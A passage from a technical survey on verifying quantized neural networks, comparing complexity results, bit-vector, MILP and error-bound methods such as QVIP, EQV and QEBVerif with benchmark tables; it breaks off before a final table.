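The network produces the first two rows as constants. The input determines $a$ and $b$. Because $x_2$ comes before $x_3$ in the claim, $x_2$ may depend only on $x_1$, so the network repeats the block $ab$. The output condition evaluates the claim on all four columns at once and requires the result to be 1111. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the row for $x_2$ equals the row for $x_1$, so the claim is true. If the claim had required $x_2$ to equal $x_3$, the row for $x_2$ would have to be 0011. No choice of $a$ and $b$ gives that row, so the claim would be false.

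Ordinary neuron operations are enough to build the rows. Shifting 1111 right by one and by two places gives 0111 and 0011. Their difference is 0100, and adding a copy of this shifted right by two places gives 0101, the row for $x_1$. The same addition turns $ab00$ into $abab$. The output condition ensures that the starting vector is 1111.

With $k$ "for every" variables there are $2^k$ cases, so each neuron needs $2^k$ bits, which is 1,048,576 bits for $k=20$. The description of the network stays short because it gives this width as a binary number, which takes only 21 digits for $k=20$. Each variable adds at most $2k+4$ neurons. A small description can therefore encode any quantified formula, and deciding such formulas is PSPACE-complete.

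Henzinger and colleagues took the result as evidence that quantized networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, and as a partial explanation for the slower tools. Sena and colleagues cite it as proof that quantization makes the problem harder. Alsmann and colleagues disagree, attributing the added difficulty to the richer conditions rather than to quantization. They also distinguish networks already stored in their final format from networks whose format is given as a separate number.

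| Network and arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, separate floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights, any separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

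In the second row, every stored weight uses the format's full width, so the width can't exceed the size of the description. The evidence for a counterexample is then short even under bit-vector conditions. PSPACE-hardness requires both bit-vector conditions and a width written separately in binary, as in the construction above.

Henzinger and colleagues left open whether their problem is harder than PSPACE. For fixed-point formats, Alsmann and colleagues show that it is not. They check a computation one bit position at a time, starting with the lowest, as in addition by hand. The checker stores its position, a carry for each operation and some information about rounding, but never an entire number, so polynomial memory is enough. This method fails for general floating-point formats, because the checker must align two numbers with different exponents before adding them, and may need to store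 exponentially many bits to do so. The exact complexity of the floating-point case is still open, but it lies between PSPACE and NEXPTIME (problems whose evidence may be exponentially long).

The brief proof for linear conditions with a separate format relies on the fact that solvable linear programs have short solutions, but it leaves out how rounding affects this. That entry is therefore less certain than the one for already quantized networks, whose proof only requires running the network.

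### What this means for an 8-bit network

A finished 8-bit network belongs in the second row, so finding a counterexample is NP-complete, just as it is for a real-valued network. PSPACE-hardness therefore does not explain why bit-vector tools are slow on such networks. Henzinger and colleagues point instead to the activation function. A real-valued ReLU has two linear pieces, which linear programming handles well. An 8-bit ReLU is a staircase with 256 flat steps, and linear programming becomes extremely inefficient when it must treat each step as a separate case.

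Alsmann and colleagues conclude that exact verification of quantized networks is feasible without asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued solvers. This conclusion is about complexity classes, and two NP-complete problems can still differ greatly in how long solvers take on instances of practical size.

NP-completeness does not establish how fast the best algorithm can be. Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for that, which states that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. The translation above turns $n$ variables into $n$ network inputs, so the hypothesis implied that finding counterexamples takes time exponential in the number of inputs. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same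 month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found.

Arguments that network verification must take exponential time no longer have that support. The NP-completeness results still hold because they rely only on translations between problems, and whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms remains open. The refutation alone has no consequences for practical verifiers. The new bound describes growth as $n$ tends to infinity, and in a bit-blasted network $n$ counts every intermediate bit. The additions in the first layer of the MNIST network alone produce millions of these variables, so an algorithm that is subexponential in $n$ could still be slower than trying every input.

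### Quantized networks as proofs about hardware

Exact bit-vector checking is practical for very small networks, and networks of that size are useful for verifying digital circuits. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) verifies circuits using a small quantized network as the proof.

A typical property of a circuit is that some event keeps happening forever. In one example, a buffer's counter rises to 7, falls to 0 and rises again, and the buffer must become full again and again. To prove this, it is enough to find a ranking function, which assigns each state of the circuit a whole number no lower than some fixed limit. The number must fall at every clock tick while the buffer is not full. Here it falls from 14, just after the buffer was full, to 1, when it is full again. Because the number cannot keep falling forever, the buffer must eventually fill up.

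The difficulty is to find such a function. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues run the circuit from random states, record pairs of consecutive states, and train a network $V$ whose output should fall whenever the ranking function has to. For a recorded step from state $r$ to state $r'$, the training error is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(V(r')-V(r)+\epsilon\right)$$

if the value must fall at that step. If it only must not rise, $\epsilon$ is left out. The training error has to reach exactly zero. They then round the network to fixed-point integers and ask the solver Bitwuzla whether the circuit has any step at which the integer network breaks the rule. If there is none, the property is proved. If there is one, it joins the training data and the process starts again.

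Rounding cannot invalidate this kind of proof, because the certificate is the integer network itself, and the solver checks it together with the circuit in the same bit-vector arithmetic. If rounding has made the network an invalid certificate, the check fails.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, but negative numbers still slowed Bitwuzla down considerably. The encoding therefore adds up the products with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, and subtracts once at the end. It also replaces multiplications with shifts and additions.

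The benchmark consisted of 194 tasks derived from ten common circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task.

| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Commercial model checker X | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |
| Commercial model checker Y | 0 |

Neural certificates were faster than both academic tools, nuXmv and ABC, on 67 percent of the tasks and at least ten times faster on 34 percent. They did worst on a display controller, where training got stuck on all ten tasks. On a simple data transmitter, the method took from half a minute to half an hour, while most runs of the competing tools took less than two seconds. The method can prove properties but cannot refute them, because failing to find a ranking function does not show that the circuit is faulty.

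On 97 percent of the tasks, checking the network took longer than training it, even with 13 hidden neurons. With hidden layers of 15 and 8 neurons, the method completed only 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 93 percent for the standard size, and it was slower on nearly all the tasks it completed. With layers of 3 and 2 neurons, it completed 25 percent, because the network was too small to represent most of the ranking functions. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues used a general-purpose bit-vector solver throughout and left solvers designed for quantized networks to future work.

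## Integer linear programming for multi-bit networks

An integer linear programming (ILP) solver can take a neuron's weighted sum without splitting it into bits, but rounding and clamping are not linear. In 2022, QVIP and a paper from a separate group at IIT Kanpur each presented an exact way to handle these operations.

### Each neuron as a staircase

A neuron's output is a step function of the sum before rounding, and this function combines rounding, clamping and ReLU. A 6-bit unsigned output has 64 levels. The output is 0 for sums below 0.5, 3 for sums from 2.5 up to but not including 3.5, and 63 for sums of 62.5 or more.

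QVIP gives each step its own 0/1 variable, where $v_t = 1$ means that the output is $t$. In the running example, the first hidden neuron has weights 9 and −20, and four constraints describe it completely:

$$\begin{aligned}
v_0+v_1+\dots+v_{63} &= 1\\
y &= 0\,v_0+1\,v_1+\dots+63\,v_{63}\\
(9x_1-20x_2)/16 &< 0.5\,v_0+1.5\,v_1+\dots+62.5\,v_{62}+M\,v_{63}\\
(9x_1-20x_2)/16 &\ge -M\,v_0+0.5\,v_1+1.5\,v_2+\dots+62.5\,v_{63}
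\end{aligned}$$

The first line selects exactly one step, and the second sets the output to that step's value. The last two lines require the sum to lie between the ends of the selected step. The bottom step has no lower end and the top step has no upper end, so a very large constant $M$ replaces infinity.

For the input (10, 2) the sum is 3.125. If $v_3=1$, the last two lines become $3.125<3.5$ and $3.125\ge 2.5$, which both hold. Setting $v_2=1$ would require $3.125<2.5$, and setting $v_4=1$ would require $3.125\ge3.5$, so the solver has to set $y=3$, which is what the network computes. The other three neurons have the same four constraints with their own weights.

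The whole example needs 16 constraints and 256 of these 0/1 variables. A larger network still needs four constraints per neuron, but each extra bit doubles the number of variables. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues tested has 74 neurons after the input layer, so it needs 4,736 0/1 variables at 6 bits and 75,776 at 10 bits.

### Adding the input region and the property

For radius 4 around (10, 2), the region is two ranges, $6\le x_1\le 14$ and $0\le x_2\le 6$. QVIP can also limit how many inputs change or how much they change in total, using one extra variable per input. A limit on Euclidean distance is a quadratic constraint, but Gurobi, the commercial solver that QVIP calls, supports these.

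The network assigns (10, 2) to the second class. Ties go to the first class, so a counterexample is any input in the region whose outputs satisfy $o_1\ge o_2$. QVIP expresses this with a 0/1 variable $p$:

$$o_1 \ge o_2 + M(p-1), \qquad o_1 < o_2 + Mp, \qquad p\ge 1$$

When $p=1$, the first inequality requires $o_1\ge o_2$ and the second holds automatically. When $p=0$, the second applies and the first holds automatically. With only two classes $p$ is unnecessary, but with ten classes there is one such variable for each wrong class, and the last condition requires their sum to be at least 1. A wrong class that comes after the right one must outscore it by at least 1, because ties go to the earlier class.

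Gurobi then looks for whole numbers that satisfy all the constraints. Such solvers first drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If some $v_t$ comes out fractional, they split the problem into one case with $v_t=0$ and another with $v_t=1$, and they discard a case when its linear program has no solution. In the example, the solver could return (10, 3), with hidden values 2 and 18 and both outputs equal to 10. If it finds no solution, the network is robust in the region.

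### Removing steps and searching for the largest radius

In a small region, neurons can't reach most of their steps, and QVIP uses interval analysis to find these unreachable steps before it writes the constraints. In the radius-4 region, the first hidden neuron can only range from 0 to 8 and the second from 9 to 27. The first output then lies between 0 and 17, and the second between 4 and 18. This leaves 9, 19, 18 and 15 steps, or 61 variables instead of 256. If the bounds show that a neuron always sits at one of its limits, QVIP replaces it with a constant.

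Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of interval analysis on 700 input regions of one 6-bit network. It removed a large share of the variables and usually shortened the solving time, but it removed fewer as the radius grew, because wider input ranges leave more steps reachable. Many large regions can still be solved quickly because they contain a counterexample that the solver soon finds.

To find the maximum robustness radius, QVIP runs the verifier repeatedly. It tests radius 1, then 10, then 20 and so on until a test fails, then repeatedly halves the gap between the largest radius that passed and the smallest that failed. If the maximum is 13, it tests 1, 10, 20, 15, 12, 13 and 14. Halving works because each region contains all the smaller ones, so a network that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the solver maximize the radius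 directly, but this worked only on small networks.

### QVIP compared with bit-vector solving

The evaluation used networks with 858 to 894 neurons, including 784 input pixels, which left 74 to 110 neurons for the solver to handle. Each pixel had 8 bits. The comparison below is with the improved bit-vector encoding of Henzinger and colleagues, on 6-bit networks at radii 1 to 4. Each tool had one processor thread and two hours per query. The times cover only the queries that the bit-vector tool solved.

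| Hidden layers | Queries | Solved with bit-vectors | Solved by QVIP | Total time, bit-vectors | Total time, QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 391 | 315 | 391 | 8,555 s | 14 s |
| 100 | 393 | 108 | 366 | 6,996 s | 57 s |
| 64, 32 | 196 | 24 | 122 | 24,142 s | 50 s |
| 64 (Fashion MNIST) | 264 | 193 | 263 | 9,685 s | 24 s |

QVIP was about 120 to 630 times faster on these queries, so the claimed gain of two orders of magnitude holds for every network. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many case distinctions in the bit-vector formula slow the SMT solver down, but they did not test this.

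QVIP was then run with 28 threads on larger radii and other bit-widths. Each cell gives the share of queries solved within two hours and the average time taken to solve them.

| Hidden layers | Bits | Radius 4 | Radius 10 | Radius 20 | Radius 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 96%, 229 s | 65%, 576 s | 97%, 276 s | 100%, 29 s |
| 100 | 6 | 88%, 128 s | 28%, 1,107 s | 69%, 574 s | 92%, 222 s |
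| 100 | 8 | 100%, 0.3 s | 100%, 0.8 s | 100%, 3.9 s | 62%, 144 s |
| 100 | 10 | 100%, 0.3 s | 100%, 1.1 s | 100%, 1.8 s | 92%, 32 s |
| 64, 32 | 4 | 45%, 348 s | 33%, 1,546 s | 75%, 1,252 s | 89%, 550 s |
| 64, 32 | 6 | 24%, 974 s | 10%, 1,137 s | 30%, 1,510 s | 74%, 952 s |
| 64, 32 | 8 | 100%, 0.5 s | 100%, 3.0 s | 100%, 44 s | 74%, 513 s |
| 64, 32 | 10 | 100%, 0.9 s | 100%, 1.6 s | 100%, 346 s | 100%, 569 s |

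The 10-bit networks have 16 times as many steps per neuron as the 6-bit ones, yet they were far easier to verify at most radii. Difficulty depends more on how close the radius is to the point where the network stops being robust. Well below that point, the bounds are almost enough to prove the property, and well above it, counterexamples are plentiful. The 6-bit network with two hidden layers was hardest at radius 6, where QVIP solved 2 of 50 queries. For the 4-bit and 6-bit networks, a radius of 30 was easier than 10, so handling a radius of 30 does not by itself show that a verifier is strong.

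### More bits and more robustness

Networks with different bit widths had nearly the same accuracy. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, it stayed between 97.3 and 97.6 percent from 4 to 10 bits. Robustness differed much more, and at a given radius the networks with more bits were robust on more images. With one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the average maximum radius was 5 at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. These averages cover only the images on which the search finished, 59 of 100 at 4 bits and 68 of 100 at 6 bits, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

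Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Giacobbe and colleagues' earlier finding that robustness can rise and fall as bits are added, and attribute the difference to their own use of quantization-aware training instead of post-training quantization.

The two results can be reconciled more simply. Giacobbe and colleagues found the rises and falls on individual images, but their average robustness also rose with the number of bits. QVIP's results are shares and averages over many images, which can rise steadily while single images switch back and forth. They don't show that quantization-aware training removes the switching. Each bit-width also had its own separately trained network, so some of the difference may come from training rather than the width, although the same trend appeared in all three MNIST architectures.

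### Rounding with two inequalities

A staircase with one variable per step is not the only exact encoding. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, the IIT Kanpur paper, model hardware that rounds down by shifting. If $s$ is the integer sum and the shift is $F$ places, the output $y$ is the whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{s}{2^F} - c \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{s}{2^F}, \qquad 1-2^{-F}\le c<1$$

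For $s=55$ and $F=2$, the quotient is 13.75. With $c=0.75$, the integer $y$ must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13. Clamping and ReLU need a few more constraints, with 0/1 variables that determine whether to use a value or its limit. The number of variables does not depend on the number of bits, and solving time stayed fairly stable in tests from 4 to 16 bits.

The encoding also lets each neuron have its own number format. It aligns the incoming values by shifting them to the smallest number of fractional bits among them, using the same pair of inequalities.

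The next table gives the average time for solved queries and, in brackets, the number of timeouts. The time limit was 60 seconds for the first row and an hour for the rest. The bit-vector baseline is the fixed-point theory of Baranowski and colleagues, which lacks the later simplifications.

| Task and hidden layers | Queries | MILP, 1 thread | MILP, 8 threads | Bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
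| MNIST, 16, 16 | 100 | 8.4 s (0) | 6.2 s (0) | none solved |
| MNIST, ten layers of 10 | 100 | 592 s (14) | 129 s (0) | none solved |
| MNIST, 256, 256 | 100 | 451 s (8) | 162 s (0) | none solved |
| Vehicle collision prediction | 500 | 2.7 s (0) | 1.6 s (0) | 26 s (0) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, six layers of 50 | 180 | 89 s (40) | 17 s (20) | 230 s (5) |

The last row is an exception, because bit-vector solving settled more of the aircraft queries than linear programming did. Mistry and colleagues suspect that the linear programming solver got stuck in the wrong part of the search. Running eight differently configured searches in parallel halved the timeouts. They name computing bounds in advance as the next improvement to their method. The choice of solver also matters, since Gurobi solved all 500 queries on the vehicle task while the free solver GLPK solved 309.

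Their MNIST networks used 8-bit numbers with 4 fractional bits, or 5 in one benchmark. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 4 fractional bits allow only 17 gray levels, against QVIP's 256. The regions therefore contain far fewer inputs, so the larger network sizes are not directly comparable with QVIP's.

Mistry and colleagues also report that MILP solved all 800 queries, while the improved bit-vector encoding timed out on 288. The 288 looks wrong, because it equals 800 minus the 512 queries that Henzinger and colleagues solved, but they posed only 655, so at most 143 timed out. Both methods had median times of roughly 5 seconds, and MILP's advantage lies in the hard queries.

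### Search and bounds before the solver

Networks quantized with PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework, follow the more general rule with an arbitrary scale $s$ and a zero-point $z$, so an integer $q$ stands for the real number $s(q-z)$. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, a neuron computes

$$y = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(z_y + \frac{s_w s_x}{s_y}\sum_i (w_i - z_w)(x_i - z_x) + b\right),\; z_y,\; \mathrm{ub}\right)$$

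where the subscripts $w$, $x$ and $y$ mark the scales and zero-points of the weights, inputs and output. The lower limit is $z_y$ because that integer represents zero, so clipping there applies ReLU. Two inequalities encode the rounding, much as in the IIT Kanpur method but centred on the nearest integer. Two choices between a value and a limit encode the clipping.

Their tool, EQV, calls the ILP solver only when two cheaper methods fail.

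- A gradient-based attack looks for a counterexample. It runs on a copy of the network that keeps the rounded values and uses the straight-through estimator for the gradients. If the attack succeeds, the query is settled.
- Bound propagation in Marabou, the verifier from Barrett's group, tries to prove the property. It handles clipping by rewriting it as two ReLUs. If the bounds are too loose for a proof, EQV passes them on to the solver, where they narrow the search.

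The bounds help most when the radius is small, and the attack when it is large. On a convolutional network at radius 4, the plain ILP encoding timed out on 94 of 100 images with a limit of 300 seconds each, while EQV settled all 100 in 205 seconds total. Nearly all of this gain came from the bounds. On a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons at radius 16, the plain encoding and the version with bounds each timed out on 99 images. Adding the attack cut the timeouts to 50, because many of the images had counterexamples that the solver had not found in time.

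With 30 minutes per image, EQV gave the following results. Each cell lists the percentages of images proved robust, shown to be vulnerable and left undecided. The network misclassifies any remaining images even without perturbation.

| Network | Accuracy | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 100 | 97.7% | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
| Two layers of 256 | 98.2% | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
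| Two layers of 512 | 98.3% | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| Small convolutional | 95.4% | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

The largest network has 1,034 neurons after the input layer and about 669,000 weights, compared with 110 neurons and 79,400 weights for the widest network in QVIP's evaluation. Huang and colleagues call this more than twice the size of anything verified before, counting the 784 inputs in both networks. They overlook the IIT Kanpur network with two layers of 256, which has 1,306 neurons by the same count. Beyond radius 4, EQV left most images undecided on its largest network, and more time or processors helped little. Running the solver and the bound computation on 20 threads gave an improvement of less than 10 percent.

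EQV also looks much faster than QVIP. On networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons at radius 4, QVIP timed out on 30 of 100 images, while even the plain ILP encoding finished all of them in about 3 seconds each. Huang and colleagues, who include QVIP's first author, warn that the comparison is only for reference, because QVIP cannot read PyTorch's number format and the two tools therefore ran on networks with different weights. In QVIP's own evaluation, an 8-bit network with these layer sizes took 0.3 seconds per image at this radius, with no timeouts. The weights can evidently change QVIP's solving time by more than the reported difference between the tools.

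Huang and colleagues also compared four quantized networks with their real-valued originals. The originals resisted attack more often at small radii, while the quantized versions did so more often at large radii. However, the measure counts unresolved images as resisting attack, and the quantized networks had more of these, so some of their apparent lead at large radii may be due to counterexamples that the verifier did not find in time.

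### Exact for which arithmetic

Each of these encodings is exact only for its own rounding rule. QVIP rounds to the nearest integer, while the IIT Kanpur method rounds down, and this difference changes the verification result in the two-input example. When the first input ranges from 8 to 12 and the second from 0 to 2, QVIP's arithmetic assigns all 15 inputs to the second class. At (8, 2), the hidden values are 2 and 14, and the outputs before rounding are 7.25 and 7.75. Rounding to nearest gives 7 and 8, so the result is the second class, but rounding down gives 7 and 7, and the tie goes to the first class. The robustness proof for a device that rounds to nearest therefore does not hold for one that rounds down by shifting bits.

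Mistry and colleagues assume that arithmetic saturates on overflow. They note that SMT solvers support wrap-around natively, while MILP solvers have no direct way to express it. Their paper is inconsistent about the saturation limits. The general formula gives −128 and 127 for 8-bit values, but the worked examples clamp at −256 and 255. A sum of 200 would stay 200 in the examples but become 127 on an 8-bit device.

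Huang and colleagues describe EQV as the first formal tool to capture precisely the quantization scheme of popular frameworks. Their equations include the scales and zero-points that the other two encodings leave out, but treat the combined factor $s_w s_x/s_y$, which is generally not a power of two, as an exact number. If the factor is 0.0123 and the sum is 5,813, the product is 71.4999, which rounds to 71. A device that stores the factor as 0.012301 gets about 71.506 and outputs 72. The encoding also rounds exact ties up, whereas some software rounds them to the even integer. A proof about the deployed network therefore depends on how the software library or chip performs the rescaling, as well as on the scales stored in the model file.

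### When the solver itself rounds

Gurobi computes in floating point and accepts solutions that satisfy the constraints to within small tolerances. This matters for encodings that depend on strict inequalities and huge constants.

Gurobi supports $\le$ but not $<$, so QVIP replaces $a<b$ with $a+\epsilon\le b$. In the example, sums are multiples of 1/16, so any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/16 gives the same answers as a strict inequality. A larger value, such as $\epsilon=0.1$, could produce wrong results. A sum of 3.4375 would then fit neither the step for 3, since 3.5375 exceeds 3.5, nor the step for 4, which starts at 3.5. The solver would exclude every input that produces this sum, and if one of them were a counterexample, it could report a vulnerable network as robust.

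Arbitrary scales make a safe $\epsilon$ harder to choose. Huang and colleagues state that a proper $\epsilon$ can be found from the factor $s_w s_x/s_y$. With a factor of 0.0123, neighbouring sums are 0.0123 apart after scaling, but one scaled sum is 71.4999, only 0.0001 below the tie at 71.5. An $\epsilon$ of half the spacing would exclude this sum, so $\epsilon$ has to be below 0.0001. Factors with more digits can bring sums even closer to a tie, until the necessary $\epsilon$ is smaller than the solver's tolerance.

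The constant $M$ can also cause the opposite error, where the solver accepts a computation that the network never performs. Suppose $M$ is ten million and the solver accepts any value within $10^{-5}$ of a whole number as an integer. It may then set $v_{63}$ to $10^{-7}$ instead of 0 in the first hidden neuron, which adds 1 to the upper end of every step. For the input (10, 2), the sum 3.125 then fits the step for 2 as well as the step for 3. With hidden values 2 and 17, both outputs round to 9 and the tie goes to the first class, so the solver could report the original input as a counterexample to its own classification.

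Zhang and colleagues say only that $M$ is extremely large. Interval analysis bounds this neuron's sum at 7.875 in the radius-4 region, so a much smaller constant would work, but QVIP's simplified constraints keep $M$.

Mistry and colleagues set Gurobi's integrality tolerance to $10^{-9}$. They also note that if the constant $c$ in their rounding rule is too small, some sums have no permitted output and the problem becomes infeasible, which the tool would report as a successful proof. They recommend $c=1-2^{-2B}$ for $B$-bit numbers and consider precision problems unlikely when $B$ is small.

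This seems safe for 8 bits, but the margin is small at the 16 bits that they also tested. When the quotient is exactly 13, only the gap between $c$ and 1 rules out an output of 12, and at 16 bits that gap is about $2.3\times10^{-10}$. This is less than the tolerance they set, so the solver may accept 12. A constant in the middle of the permitted range would avoid the problem. For a shift of 8 places, $c=1-1/512$ leaves a gap of about 0.002 on either side.

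Running the integer network on a counterexample is an easy way to check it, but a false proof is harder to detect. Even with a correct encoding, the solver can produce a false proof if rounding error leads it to discard a case that contains a solution. Bit-vector solvers avoid this risk because they reason about bits instead of floating-point numbers, and the SAT solver of Yang and colleagues also produces a proof that a separate program can check. None of the three linear-programming papers describes a comparable check for the networks it reports as robust.

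## Proving that quantization or bit faults change the output only slightly

Bit-vector and linear programming methods verify a quantized network without using anything already proved about the original network. An alternative is to bound how much quantization can change the output, then use that bound to extend the original network's proof to the quantized one.

### When a proof carries over

Let $s_c(x)$ be the score that the real-valued network gives class $c$ for input $x$, and $\hat{s}_c(x)$ the quantized network's score. Suppose that throughout the input region, the winning class $w$ leads every other class by at least $m$ in the real-valued network, and quantization moves each score by at most $e$. Then

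$$\hat{s}_w-\hat{s}_c \;\ge\; (s_w-e)-(s_c+e) \;\ge\; m-2e$$

Suppose the original network's top score leads every other score by at least $m$ throughout the region, and quantization changes each score by at most $e$. If $m > 2e$, the quantized network chooses the same class as the original everywhere in the region. For example, a lead of 3 shrinks to no less than 1 if the error is at most 1, but an error of 1.5 could produce a tie.

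The robustness proof has to supply the number $m$, whereas an ordinary one shows only that the lead is positive. The proof also has to be sound, since an unsound proof about the original network guarantees nothing about the quantized one. If $m$ is at most $2e$, this argument cannot prove that the quantized network is robust, though it may still be, because quantization often moves both scores in the same direction.

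### Following the difference through both networks

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, presented the first sound and complete method for bounding the error when both weights and neuron values are quantized. Their example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

| | Real-valued network | Quantized network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | $1.2x_1-0.2x_2$ | $1.25x_1-0.25x_2$ |
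| Second hidden neuron | $-0.7x_1+0.8x_2$ | $-0.75x_1+0.75x_2$ |
| Output | $0.3h_1+0.7h_2$ | $0.25h_1+0.75h_2$ |

The integer inputs range from 6 to 12 and from 3 to 9. The real-valued network divides them by 15 and the quantized one by 16, so the two networks already start from slightly different values.

Bounding each network separately and subtracting the intervals overestimates how much the networks can differ. The first hidden neuron lies between 0.36 and 0.92 in the real-valued network and between 0.25 and 1 in the quantized one, so subtraction gives a difference between −0.67 and 0.64. But the two networks would have to process different inputs to reach those extremes.

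QEBVerif instead rewrites the difference between the two sums. With a tilde for the quantized network's values, expressed as fixed-point numbers,

$$\sum_k \tilde{w}_k\tilde{x}_k-\sum_k w_kx_k \;=\; \sum_k \tilde{w}_k(\tilde{x}_k-x_k)+\sum_k(\tilde{w}_k-w_k)\,x_k$$

The first sum on the right contains the error from the previous layer, and the second contains the error from rounding the weights. Both are small. QEBVerif then adds the bias error and half a rounding step (0.125 here) in each direction. The first hidden neuron's difference lies between −0.194 and 0.133. Rounding the neuron's own value accounts for 0.25 of this interval's width of 0.33.

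QEBVerif next handles the activation functions. A ReLU can be always on, always off or undecided over the region. The clamp has two limits and therefore six such patterns, so QEBVerif has rules for all 18 combinations. For the second hidden neuron, the difference before activation can be as low as −0.204. After activation, the real value is at most 0.2 and the quantized value at least 0, so the lower bound rises to −0.2.

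Repeating the first step for the output bounds the error between −0.245 and 0.118. Subtracting separate intervals would have given −0.354 to 0.330. Running both networks on all 49 inputs gives the true range, −0.152 to 0.002.

A more precise version keeps each neuron's bounds as linear expressions in the network inputs. It is based on DeepPoly, a method for real-valued networks that Zhang and colleagues extended with rules for rounding and clamping. QEBVerif subtracts one network's expressions from the other's, which cancels much of what they share, and only then inserts the input ranges.

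If the bounds are still too loose, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program and searches for an input on which the error reaches the limit. It can also pass the difference intervals of the hidden neurons to the solver as extra constraints.

The next table shows how many error bounds each method proved on MNIST without the solver. Each network has 150 tasks, one for each combination of 30 images and five error limits (1, 2, 4, 6 and 8), all with a radius of 3.

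| Hidden layers | Separate intervals, 8 bits | Difference intervals, 8 bits | Symbolic, 4 bits | Symbolic, 6 bits | Symbolic, 8 bits | Symbolic time, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 135 | 88 | 130 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 100, 100 | 0 | 66 | 49 | 88 | 108 | 2.8 s |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 512, 512 | 1 | 50 | 35 | 102 | 128 | 21 s |
| four of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 274 s |

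Depth adds more difficulty than width here, since the network with two layers of 512 neurons was easier to verify than the one with three layers of 100. The largest network has 4,106 neurons after the input layer, far more than any network in the exact linear programming papers, but the symbolic analysis proved only 18 percent of its 8-bit tasks.

The full QEBVerif method ran on 2,700 tasks with bit widths from 4 to 10 and a limit of one hour per task. The tasks used the four smaller MNIST networks and one network from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Symbolic analysis alone proved 60.2 percent of the tasks. QEBVerif settled 85.7 percent with the solver, and 88.6 percent with the solver and the extra difference constraints.

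An error limit of 8 is useful for proving robustness only if the original network's lead exceeds 16. QEBVerif also bounds the error only in the predicted class's score, while the transfer condition needs a bound for every competing score too. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with robustness directly instead of applying the condition. They found that a 4-bit network had larger errors and was less robust than its 8-bit counterpart.

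The symbolic version can also perform worse than difference intervals. On the ACAS Xu network at radius 3, its average error interval was 146 wide at 4 bits, compared with 0.7 for difference intervals, because the coarse rounding errors grew from layer to layer. At 10 bits the symbolic version did better, with an average width of 0.01 compared with 3.67.

### Rounding and clamping in one step

Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes instead. A zonotope represents each neuron as a central value plus multiples of noise variables that each range from −1 to 1. Neurons that share a noise variable vary together, a dependence that plain intervals cannot express.

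QVIP's example network, with inputs from 8 to 12 and from 0 to 2, shows the benefit. Interval analysis could not prove that the second class always wins there. Writing the inputs as $10+2\varepsilon_1$ and $1+\varepsilon_2$ gives the hidden neurons

$$h_1 = 4.375+1.125\varepsilon_1-1.25\varepsilon_2+0.5\varepsilon_3, \qquad h_2 = 16.0625+3\varepsilon_1+1.0625\varepsilon_2+0.5\varepsilon_4$$

where $\varepsilon_3$ and $\varepsilon_4$ account for rounding. Before the outputs are rounded, the second class leads by $(25h_1-3h_2)/16$. Separate intervals for $h_1$ and $h_2$ put this lead at −0.625 or more, and the zonotope raises the bound to −0.398. That is still not a proof.

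A constrained zonotope adds linear inequalities. The smallest possible sum for $h_1$ is exactly 2, so the rounded value cannot be below 2, although the formula above allows 1.5. Adding this constraint raises the lower bound on the lead to 0.133, which proves that the second class scores higher. The true minimum lead is 0.5. QVIP's network also rounds its outputs, which could turn such a small lead into a tie. Debbas and colleagues, like QEBVerif, leave the outputs unrounded.

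Their main contribution is a joint rule for rounding and clamping. It encloses the staircase function that the two operations form together in one sloping strip, $\lambda x+\mu \pm e$, which adds one noise variable per neuron. Handling the operations separately adds two and makes the bounds looser.

For a sum between −2 and 3, well below the upper limit, the rule gives $\lambda = 2/3$, $\mu = 1/2$ and $e = 5/6$. The strip's upper edge touches the staircase at $x=-2$, where the output is 0, and at $x=2.5$, where the output jumps to 3. Rounding first and then applying the standard zonotope rule for ReLU would give an error term of about 1.02 instead of 0.83. Debbas and colleagues proved that no narrower strip contains the staircase.

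One method bounds the quantization error by computing a zonotope for the original network and another for the quantized network, then subtracting one from the other. With constrained zonotopes, it then solves two linear programs per output to find the smallest and largest error.

The experiments covered ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits around a single input point. The table gives the average width of the error interval and the average time.

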